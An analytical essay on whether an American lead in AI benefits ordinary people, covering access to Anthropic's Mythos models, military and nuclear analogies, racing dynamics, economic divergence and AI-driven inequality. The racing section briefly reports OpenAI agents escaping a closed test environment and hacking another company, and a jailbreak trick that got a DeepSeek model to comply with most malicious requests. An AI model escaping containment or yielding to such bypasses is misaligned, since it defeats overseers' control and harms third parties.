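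In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes how quickly AI will transform armed forces. He found that electricity took decades to do so, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that approving a model for secret American military work can take over 12 months. He cites reports that the United States used a 20-month-old Claude model to plan recent operations against Iran.

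Slow approval doesn't cancel a lead if both sides are equally slow. But Graylin thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If approval took them four months and the Pentagon 12, an American lead of six months in the laboratory would become a Chinese lead of two months in the field. Ding's research is evidence against Graylin's view, since he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology between its military and civilian industries.

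Even a military advantage may not prevent attacks. American agencies said in February 2024 that a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. American laboratories led in AI throughout that time, although their models were not yet much use to defenders. Criminals who don't expect to be caught are even harder to deter.

### Who got access to Mythos

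A few months may matter most in cybersecurity, because defenders who get a powerful model first can repair flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic tried to give defenders this head start with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on April 7, 2026 and withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All 11 are American. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

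Partners were to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output. The partners had also agreed to confidentiality terms, which Anthropic loosened in May so they could publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

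| Defender | Access to a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| 11 American launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | April 2026 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Spring 2026, for testing |
| CISA, the US civilian cyberdefence agency | Full access from about June 10 |
| About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Expansion announced June 2 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | September 2026 |

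Most foreign governments had to wait for access to the model. The Decoder reported that when Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that spring, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and that this agency could not test the model. Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their defences properly, according to The Next Web.

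The June expansion of Project Glasswing brought in more suppliers of power, water and health care (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new members, according to 9to5Mac (2026). Anthropic would not name the countries.

Being American didn't guarantee early access either. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, waited about two months for full access to Mythos Preview, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

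Then, on June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Mythos 5, the preview's successor, and Fable 5, a less powerful model that Anthropic had just released to the public. Researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

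A small group of American cybersecurity firms regained access to Mythos 5 first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The US government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get Mythos 5 until September, three months after Anthropic promised it, and still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

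The episode is good evidence that hosting the leading companies gives a government power its allies lack. Some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch". But American users also lost Fable for more than two weeks. Over 100 American and allied experts asked the US government to lift the restrictions, which critics said weakened the countries' shared defences. In October Anthropic opened its cyber models more widely, with three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

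### What the head start repaired

Anthropic's May 22, 2026 progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, shows that finding software flaws had become much easier than fixing them. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software had more trouble keeping up.

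| Serious flaws in open-source software, by May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The project was only weeks old, so many more fixes probably followed. But a longer lead would help little if nobody had time to fix the flaws.

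A Chinese model with similar abilities was openly available about five months after the preview's announcement. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives maintainers up to 90 days to fix it before publishing it. If maintainers fixed a flaw on the 90th day, users had about 60 days to install the update before the Chinese model arrived. With a lead of only three months, they would have had almost none. But Graylin points out that GPT-5.5, an American model anyone could use, already matched Mythos on some cybersecurity tests that spring, so defenders may have had less time than those five months.

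Firefox users abroad get the same update as those in the US, so Americans gained more than foreigners mainly where the software belonged to an American bank or public agency. Anthropic has also offered US state, local, tribal and territorial governments $15 million in credits for cyber defence, according to StateScoop, or about 11 cents per American household.

The larger benefit may be that a hostile government didn't get the model first. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built it, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Ding sees "some validity" in this, because Chinese rules require some companies to report software flaws to the state, though it is unclear whether the rules cover AI laboratories. If Anthropic is right, Americans had good reason to want a friendly country in the lead, and Canadians benefited for the same reason even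 though Canada didn't lead.

### Does military dominance make people richer?

If an AI lead brought military dominance, citizens might gain income as well as safety. *Military Primacy Doesn't Pay (Nearly As Much As You Think)* (Drezner, 2013) examines three ways this could happen.

Drezner found that military strength attracts investors looking for safety only up to a point, well short of dominance. He also found that allies gave a dominant power better economic terms in return for protection when two great powers competed, as in the Cold War, but less so when one stood alone. His best evidence was for a third benefit, that a dominant power keeps the peace and supports open trade, but he concluded that this takes economic as well as military strength. Other countries also share in peace and open trade.

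Richard Maass and Carla Norrlof challenged Drezner's conclusions in *Correspondence* (2014). According to the Rising Powers Initiative, one reply to Drezner is that dominance brings foreign investment, bargaining power and the benefits of issuing the world's main reserve currency. Norrlof told Congress in 2023 that economic ties would follow security ties, as they did in the Cold War. Drezner's own findings give some support to that prediction, now that China rivals the United States.

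In *Portfolio Choice, Military Protection, and Exorbitant Privilege*, Cavallino, Jimenez and Rebucci (2026) model one form such payment could take, in which an ally offers American investors unusually high returns, giving the United States a financial reason to defend it. In their data, countries with more American direct investment also tend to host more American troops, but they call this evidence preliminary because it doesn't establish causation. Even if they are right, the extra returns go first to people who own foreign investments.

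Cheaper government borrowing would benefit more people. Strain cites research by Carolin Pflueger and Pierre Yared, who found that Britain borrowed at lower interest rates than the United States before the First World War and at higher rates afterwards. But the war also left Britain deep in debt and made the United States a major lender, so military power may not have been the cause. If military dominance lowered the interest rate on $30 trillion of federal debt by 0.1 percentage points, taxpayers would save $30 billion a year, or about $230 per household, but Americans who own the bonds would earn less.

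Strain also argues that a strong navy keeps shipping cheap. After Houthi forces in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea, the price of sending a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam rose to five times its 2023 average. The United States had the world's most powerful navy, but it didn't prevent the attacks.

Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2022), in *Does the U.S. Economy Benefit from U.S. Alliances and Forward Military Presence?*, estimate that American alliances increase trade in manufactured goods and make Americans modestly better off. Cutting allies off from American AI could put this benefit at risk.

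### Four years with the only atomic bombs

On the day the government lifted its controls on Mythos, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, so those years offer some evidence of what a short lead can achieve.

The American nuclear monopoly didn't make Stalin give way. He rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. American and British planes supplied the city until he lifted the blockade the next year. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, so its advantage was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly made Stalin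 more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak.

Ordinary Americans may still have gained. The bomb may have discouraged a Soviet attack on western Europe while American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947. But voters wanted the troops home, so most would probably have returned anyway. After the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb, President Truman ordered work on a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Both countries had one by 1955, and American cities were in much greater danger than when the American nuclear monopoly began.

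The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, six to 16 times as long as the current American lead in AI. During that time the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, while China already has AI models only slightly behind the best. But a government can use AI every day for spying or cyber defence without starting a war, so a short lead in AI may be easier to use than a short nuclear monopoly was.

### Can racing make everyone less safe?

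Trying to stay ahead can also create dangers, because companies may release models before testing them properly. An accident with a powerful model could harm people in every country. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked another company, according to the German Marshall Fund.

Anthropic accepts that a close race discourages caution, but thinks the answer is a bigger lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows when a bigger lead helps. Each team chooses a level of care, *s*, from 0 to 1. More care slows the team down, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility.

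Suppose the leader is ahead by *d*, measured on the same scale as care, and both teams know it. The rival can win by being less careful than the leader by just over *d*, and winning this way is worth about *s* − *d* to the rival. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so that is the most care the leader can take and still win, up to the maximum of 1.

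With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader's level of care is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead or halving the hostility cuts that chance to 20%. If chip controls doubled both the lead and the hostility, the chance of disaster would stay at 60%.

The model treats each competitor as a single team, but a country contains several. Graylin notes that the most popular AI model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. An American company might be six months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company, so the national lead would give it little room to slow down.

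Trying to hold a rival back can also provoke it. Graylin argues that chip controls have pushed China to build its own supply chain, which will leave the United States with less influence later. Anthropic replies that China is still far behind, citing an estimate that in 2026 Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

Slowing down while other countries continue also has risks. Suppose AI development in each of two countries carries a 1% chance a year of a global disaster. If one country stops, the risk falls from about 2% to 1%, but that country gives up its advantage. The remaining developers may also be less careful. Anthropic cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

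This is a better argument against stopping than against slowing down a little. Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models, so they might slow down too if American laboratories did. An agreement could reduce the risk from both countries, and Anthropic, Ding and Graylin all support talks with China about safety. Anthropic thinks the United States would negotiate best with a large lead. Ding warns that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder, especially if each side needed to use the chips to check that the other was keeping its promises.

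### Who sets the rules?

Anthropic also argues that the political system in which the best AI is developed will shape the rules for everyone. It cites China's use of AI for surveillance in Xinjiang and its exports of similar technology to other autocracies. Ding shares the concern about surveillance but doubts that technology spreads the political system of the country it comes from. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear to the earlier American hope that the internet would spread democracy, which it did not do in China, Russia or Iran.

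A model can carry its developer's values more directly. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. But users can change an open-weight model. The American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to remove the censorship and offered that version to its customers.

Chinese leaders describe American dominance as the threat. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. China has an interest in saying this because it wants access to American chips and wants customers for its own technology. But the June order gave American allies a reason to worry too. The German Marshall Fund expects European governments to move their national security data gradually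 to European systems.

A country can also influence the rules without leading in AI. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI there, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed its code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. In the same way, Congress could regulate a Chinese chatbot sold in Ohio. Americans who fear AI surveillance by employers or the police need American laws to protect them, and Congress can pass those laws whichever country makes the best models.

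## Would far more capable AI make the lead matter more?

A lead in AI that could do almost any job, including AI research, might not follow the pattern of earlier technology leads. Cotton mills and mobile phones changed people's work but still required human workers. This AI could improve itself, and a country that wanted more workers could build them. Growth might then become so fast that a few months' head start would be worth far more to a household in Arden than the $150 a year estimated earlier.

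### How a few months could become a large gap

Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmar, have equal populations, and Belmar reaches each level of output six months after Arden. The gap in output between them depends on how fast both are growing.

| Time each economy takes to double | Arden's output compared with Belmar's |
|---|---|
| 35 years (2% growth a year) | 1% more |
| 4 years | 9% more |
| 1 year | 41% more |
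| 3 months | 4 times as much |
| 1 month | 64 times as much |

The delay is six months in every row, but more happens in six months when growth is fast. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compares this to the Tour de France, where a cyclist 30 seconds behind is further behind in metres when the road goes downhill.

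Tom Davidson goes much further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. Today a country can build more factories but can't quickly produce more people to work in them. If AI and robots could do mental and physical work, the country could use its output to build more robots, which would help produce still more. Davidson thinks growth would then keep accelerating, though he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

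In the simplest version of his argument, countries share neither goods nor ideas, and a bigger economy grows faster. Output after *t* years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* is the growth rate per unit of output. Suppose Arden starts with 60 units of output and Belmar with 40, and *k* is 0.001. Arden at first grows by 6% a year and Belmar by 4%. After ten years they produce 150 and 67 units. After 16 years they produce 1,500 and 111, and Arden's share of the total has risen from 60% to 93%. Belmar is on the same path about eight years behind. The formula gives Arden infinite output in the seventeenth year, so it can only describe rapid growth before some limit stops it.

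If other countries trade with one another, a country or group of countries needs more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. If Arden had only 40 units, the others would together be the larger economy and would outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Davidson says that Britain's share rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates suggest a smaller British rise, from about 3% in 1700 to 9% in 1870. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, the United States would have only about half of world output.

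No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the United States would have to learn to make the chipmaking machines it buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. That country could also threaten a break to demand better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

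Davidson is least sure about the effect of copying. Other countries can imitate technologies that the leader has to discover, and American companies would compete to sell them the means to do so. He imagines American AI teaching workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would leave much of the new industry in Germany. He concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies, who already have more than half of world output, trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

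A leading country could make its advantage permanent by claiming new resources before others could reach them. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system could stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology.

But a larger share of world output doesn't necessarily make people richer. As Davidson acknowledges, blocking sales abroad would lower American GDP. Suppose the leading country and the rest of the world would each produce 100 units with open trade. If the leader withheld its technology, it would produce 80 and the rest of the world 40. The leader's share would rise from half to two thirds, but its people would be a fifth poorer. They would benefit overall only if dominance later gave them something they could not have got by trading with a richer world.

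### How likely is this?

Davidson's argument depends on AI speeding up its own development, and the evidence for that has strengthened in 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. One of his main pieces of evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research is an assessment by the independent evaluator METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic.

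If AI tripled the pace of research, a rival six months behind would lack advances that used to take 18 months. But if the rival's own AI brought the same acceleration six months later, it would still be only six months behind. The lead would grow beyond six months only if the leader used its AI to get through each stage faster than the follower later did, or if the follower got stuck.

Forecasters disagree widely about when far more capable AI will arrive. On Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in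 three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a median date of just after 2100 for the automation of all human work, but it dates from 2023, which is old for such a fast-moving field.

Better research doesn't immediately produce more houses or hospital care. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel replies to a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that today's models can't automate all office work, because they are bad at learning on the job. Physical work is further behind. If AI did nine tenths of the work of building a chip factory instantly, but the rest took as long as before, factories would go up at most ten times as fast.

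Davidson estimated that the stock of machines and buildings would at first double about once a year after AI could do all human work, though he now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did then. At one doubling a year, a lead of three to eight months would make the leader's output 19% to 59% higher than the follower's. This assumes that the follower's whole economy lags by as much as its AI models do, and that it can't rent the leader's AI.

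The follower could take longer to catch up if the leading country's companies control most of the world's computing power. The chip analyst Dylan Patel predicts in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026) that these two American companies will control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. A Chinese laboratory might then know how to build an equally good model but be unable to run enough copies of it. American hospitals and small businesses would have to bid against the two companies for computing power, or buy from them.

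Secrets might also become easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would nearly stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know anything worth stealing. With a long enough head start, even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world. But rivals can also learn from a model's answers, so a company that wants to keep its AI secret may have to stop selling it. So far, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones.

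The commenter also assumes that other countries would neither attack the leader nor impose a severe trade embargo, and Davidson sets military intervention aside in his analysis. An attack or an embargo is a serious possibility if a government believes it is about to become powerless. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that countries would sabotage a rival's AI project to keep it from becoming dominant. An embargo could also hurt the leader. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets in robot motors, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025.

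A large and lasting gap between the United States and China therefore requires several uncertain things to happen together. A modest acceleration in economic growth is more plausible, and would still make a lead more valuable. Coefficient Giving cites a Forecasting Research Institute scenario of rapid AI progress in which AI experts expect economic growth of about 5% a year in 2050. At that rate, a country six months behind in everything would be about 2.4% poorer, a loss of about $1,400 a year for a household that would otherwise earn $60,000.

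### Would rich countries pull away from poor ones?

Economists have studied AI's effect on the gap between rich and poor countries more than its effect on the gap between a leader and a close rival. Coefficient Giving assumes that automation takes 15 years in rich countries and China, that a fully automated economy grows by 18% a year, and that other developing countries follow ten years behind. Under these assumptions, average income in those countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

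The delay in this model comes mainly from low wages and scarce capital. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, where a worker costs $2,000. An employer in Toronto would face much the same choice as one in Seattle, even though Canada doesn't lead in AI. According to the article itself, its conclusion matters much less if robots can't do most physical work, because poor countries could then specialise in that work.

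*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a case with no delay, in which the productivity of "robots" (including AI software) doubles in a rich country and a poor one at the same time. The rich country starts with 15 times the poor country's income per person. In the basic version of the model, the two countries differ only in how productively they use labour and machines.

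In their model, the rich country's robots per worker divided by the poor country's equals the ratio of their wages raised to the power σ, which measures how easily robots replace people. If wages are ten times as high in the rich country and σ is 1, it uses ten times as many robots per worker, and both countries gain equally from better robots. If σ is 3, it uses 1,000 times as many. Better robots then raise the rich country's GDP per person by about 39% in the long run, while the poor country gains much less. The poor country's GDP falls for a while because investors move their money to the rich country, where robots yield higher returns.

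Both countries get the better robots at the same time, so none of this divergence comes from leading. The divergence also doesn't guarantee that workers in the rich country benefit. When σ is 3, wages at first fall in both countries. In a version with two kinds of workers, unskilled workers' pay can fall permanently, and it falls further in the rich country because companies there install more robots.

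Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at the terms of trade. Poor countries often export goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make. If AI lowers the world's demand for that labour, the price of those exports falls, and the whole exporting country can become poorer while the world gets richer. The same can happen to an oil exporter if AI helps its customers use less oil.

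They work out which countries lose when machines take over slightly more of the world's production. If capital earns a share α of income and the world has *k* units of capital per worker, a country loses when its capital per worker, as a fraction of the world average, is below

[1 − (1 − α) ln k] / (1 + α ln k)

Capital here includes workers' skills, and *k* is scaled so that automation becomes profitable at *k* = 1. With α = 0.35 and *k* = 2, countries with less than 44% of the average capital per worker lose and the others gain. Over time, higher profits may lead to enough investment to raise wages again, unless natural resources run short.

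Again, the countries that gain are those with a lot of capital, whether or not they lead. But Korinek and Stiglitz give one reason leading might matter. AI tends to create a few "superstar firms" that serve the whole world from a handful of powerful countries. Those countries would collect monopoly profits from everyone else, so it matters who owns the firms.

### Who would own a dominant economy?

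*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, considers what happens when machines no longer need workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so adding capital has normally lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which helped limit inequality. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove that limit, and nearly all income would eventually go to whoever owns the machines.

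In the United States, the richest 1% of households own 54% of the listed shares that households hold. The next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. Suppose automation raised the average American household's income to $1 million a year, and all of it came from shares divided in these proportions. The average household in the bottom half would get $20,000, and the average household in the next 40% would get $150,000. A country could therefore become much richer while many of its people became poorer.

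This is a deliberately bleak example. It leaves out taxes and wages, and Trammell notes that wages could be very high even in a fully automated economy. It also leaves out homes, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. But Trammell expects an ordinary house near Kansas City to gain little value from automation, since it doesn't help anyone make robots or chips.

The leading country's residents would have no automatic advantage as owners, because foreigners can buy the same shares. Norwegians, who own shares through their state fund, would do better than most Americans.

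Trammell thinks that redistribution should in some ways become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage them to work. But capital can move abroad to avoid tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much as the high-tax one after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this will take no more than a year.

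He therefore favours an internationally agreed progressive tax on capital. The race for AI dominance would work against such an agreement, since the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others. A government determined to win would have a reason to keep taxes on AI companies low, just when its citizens most needed the money. Once dominant, it could raise those taxes more safely because the owners would have fewer places to go, but it might choose not to.

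### Would the state still need its people?

A state that no longer depends on workers may have less reason to provide for them. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments build schools and roads largely because productive citizens pay taxes, and because unhappy ones can vote leaders out or revolt. If AI companies provided most of the revenue and machines did most of the work, including policing and fighting, both reasons would weaken. Competition between states would add to the pressure to spend less on citizens, because that money could be used to stay ahead.

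Drago and Laine base their argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They suggest watching for rich countries' budgets becoming more like Saudi Arabia's.

However, resource wealth doesn't have the same effect everywhere. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog think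 rulers share more when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

Democracies have a better record. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided the harm. Norway is the usual example. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using data going back to 1800, found in 2011 that relying on natural resources does not promote dictatorship in the long run. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only in the late 1970s, after many governments had taken control of their oil industries.

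If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money from AI. In the United States, private companies would receive it first, so the government might not become independent of voters the way an oil state does. The companies might instead become powerful enough to resist taxation.

Democracies already spend heavily on people who don't work. About a third of the US federal budget goes on Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired people, and politicians who threaten either programme expect to lose votes. This is good evidence that people can keep government support without producing anything, as long as elections still decide who governs. But retired people paid into these programmes while they worked, and most of their children are paying into them now.

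The evidence from oil is also limited because even the richest oil state needs people to serve as soldiers and officials, and they can refuse orders. Trammell suggests that people might keep some power through their ability to cause damage, which AI could increase. A reader replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government that feared its citizens might want a smaller population. The objection seems stronger, and few people would want to live in a democracy that depended on such threats.

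The leading country's citizens would still have one advantage over a Canadian with the same AI and the same shares, because they could vote for the government that controlled the dominant economy. But their votes would no longer count if that government had become dominant by first seizing power at home, as Davidson thinks a small group might.
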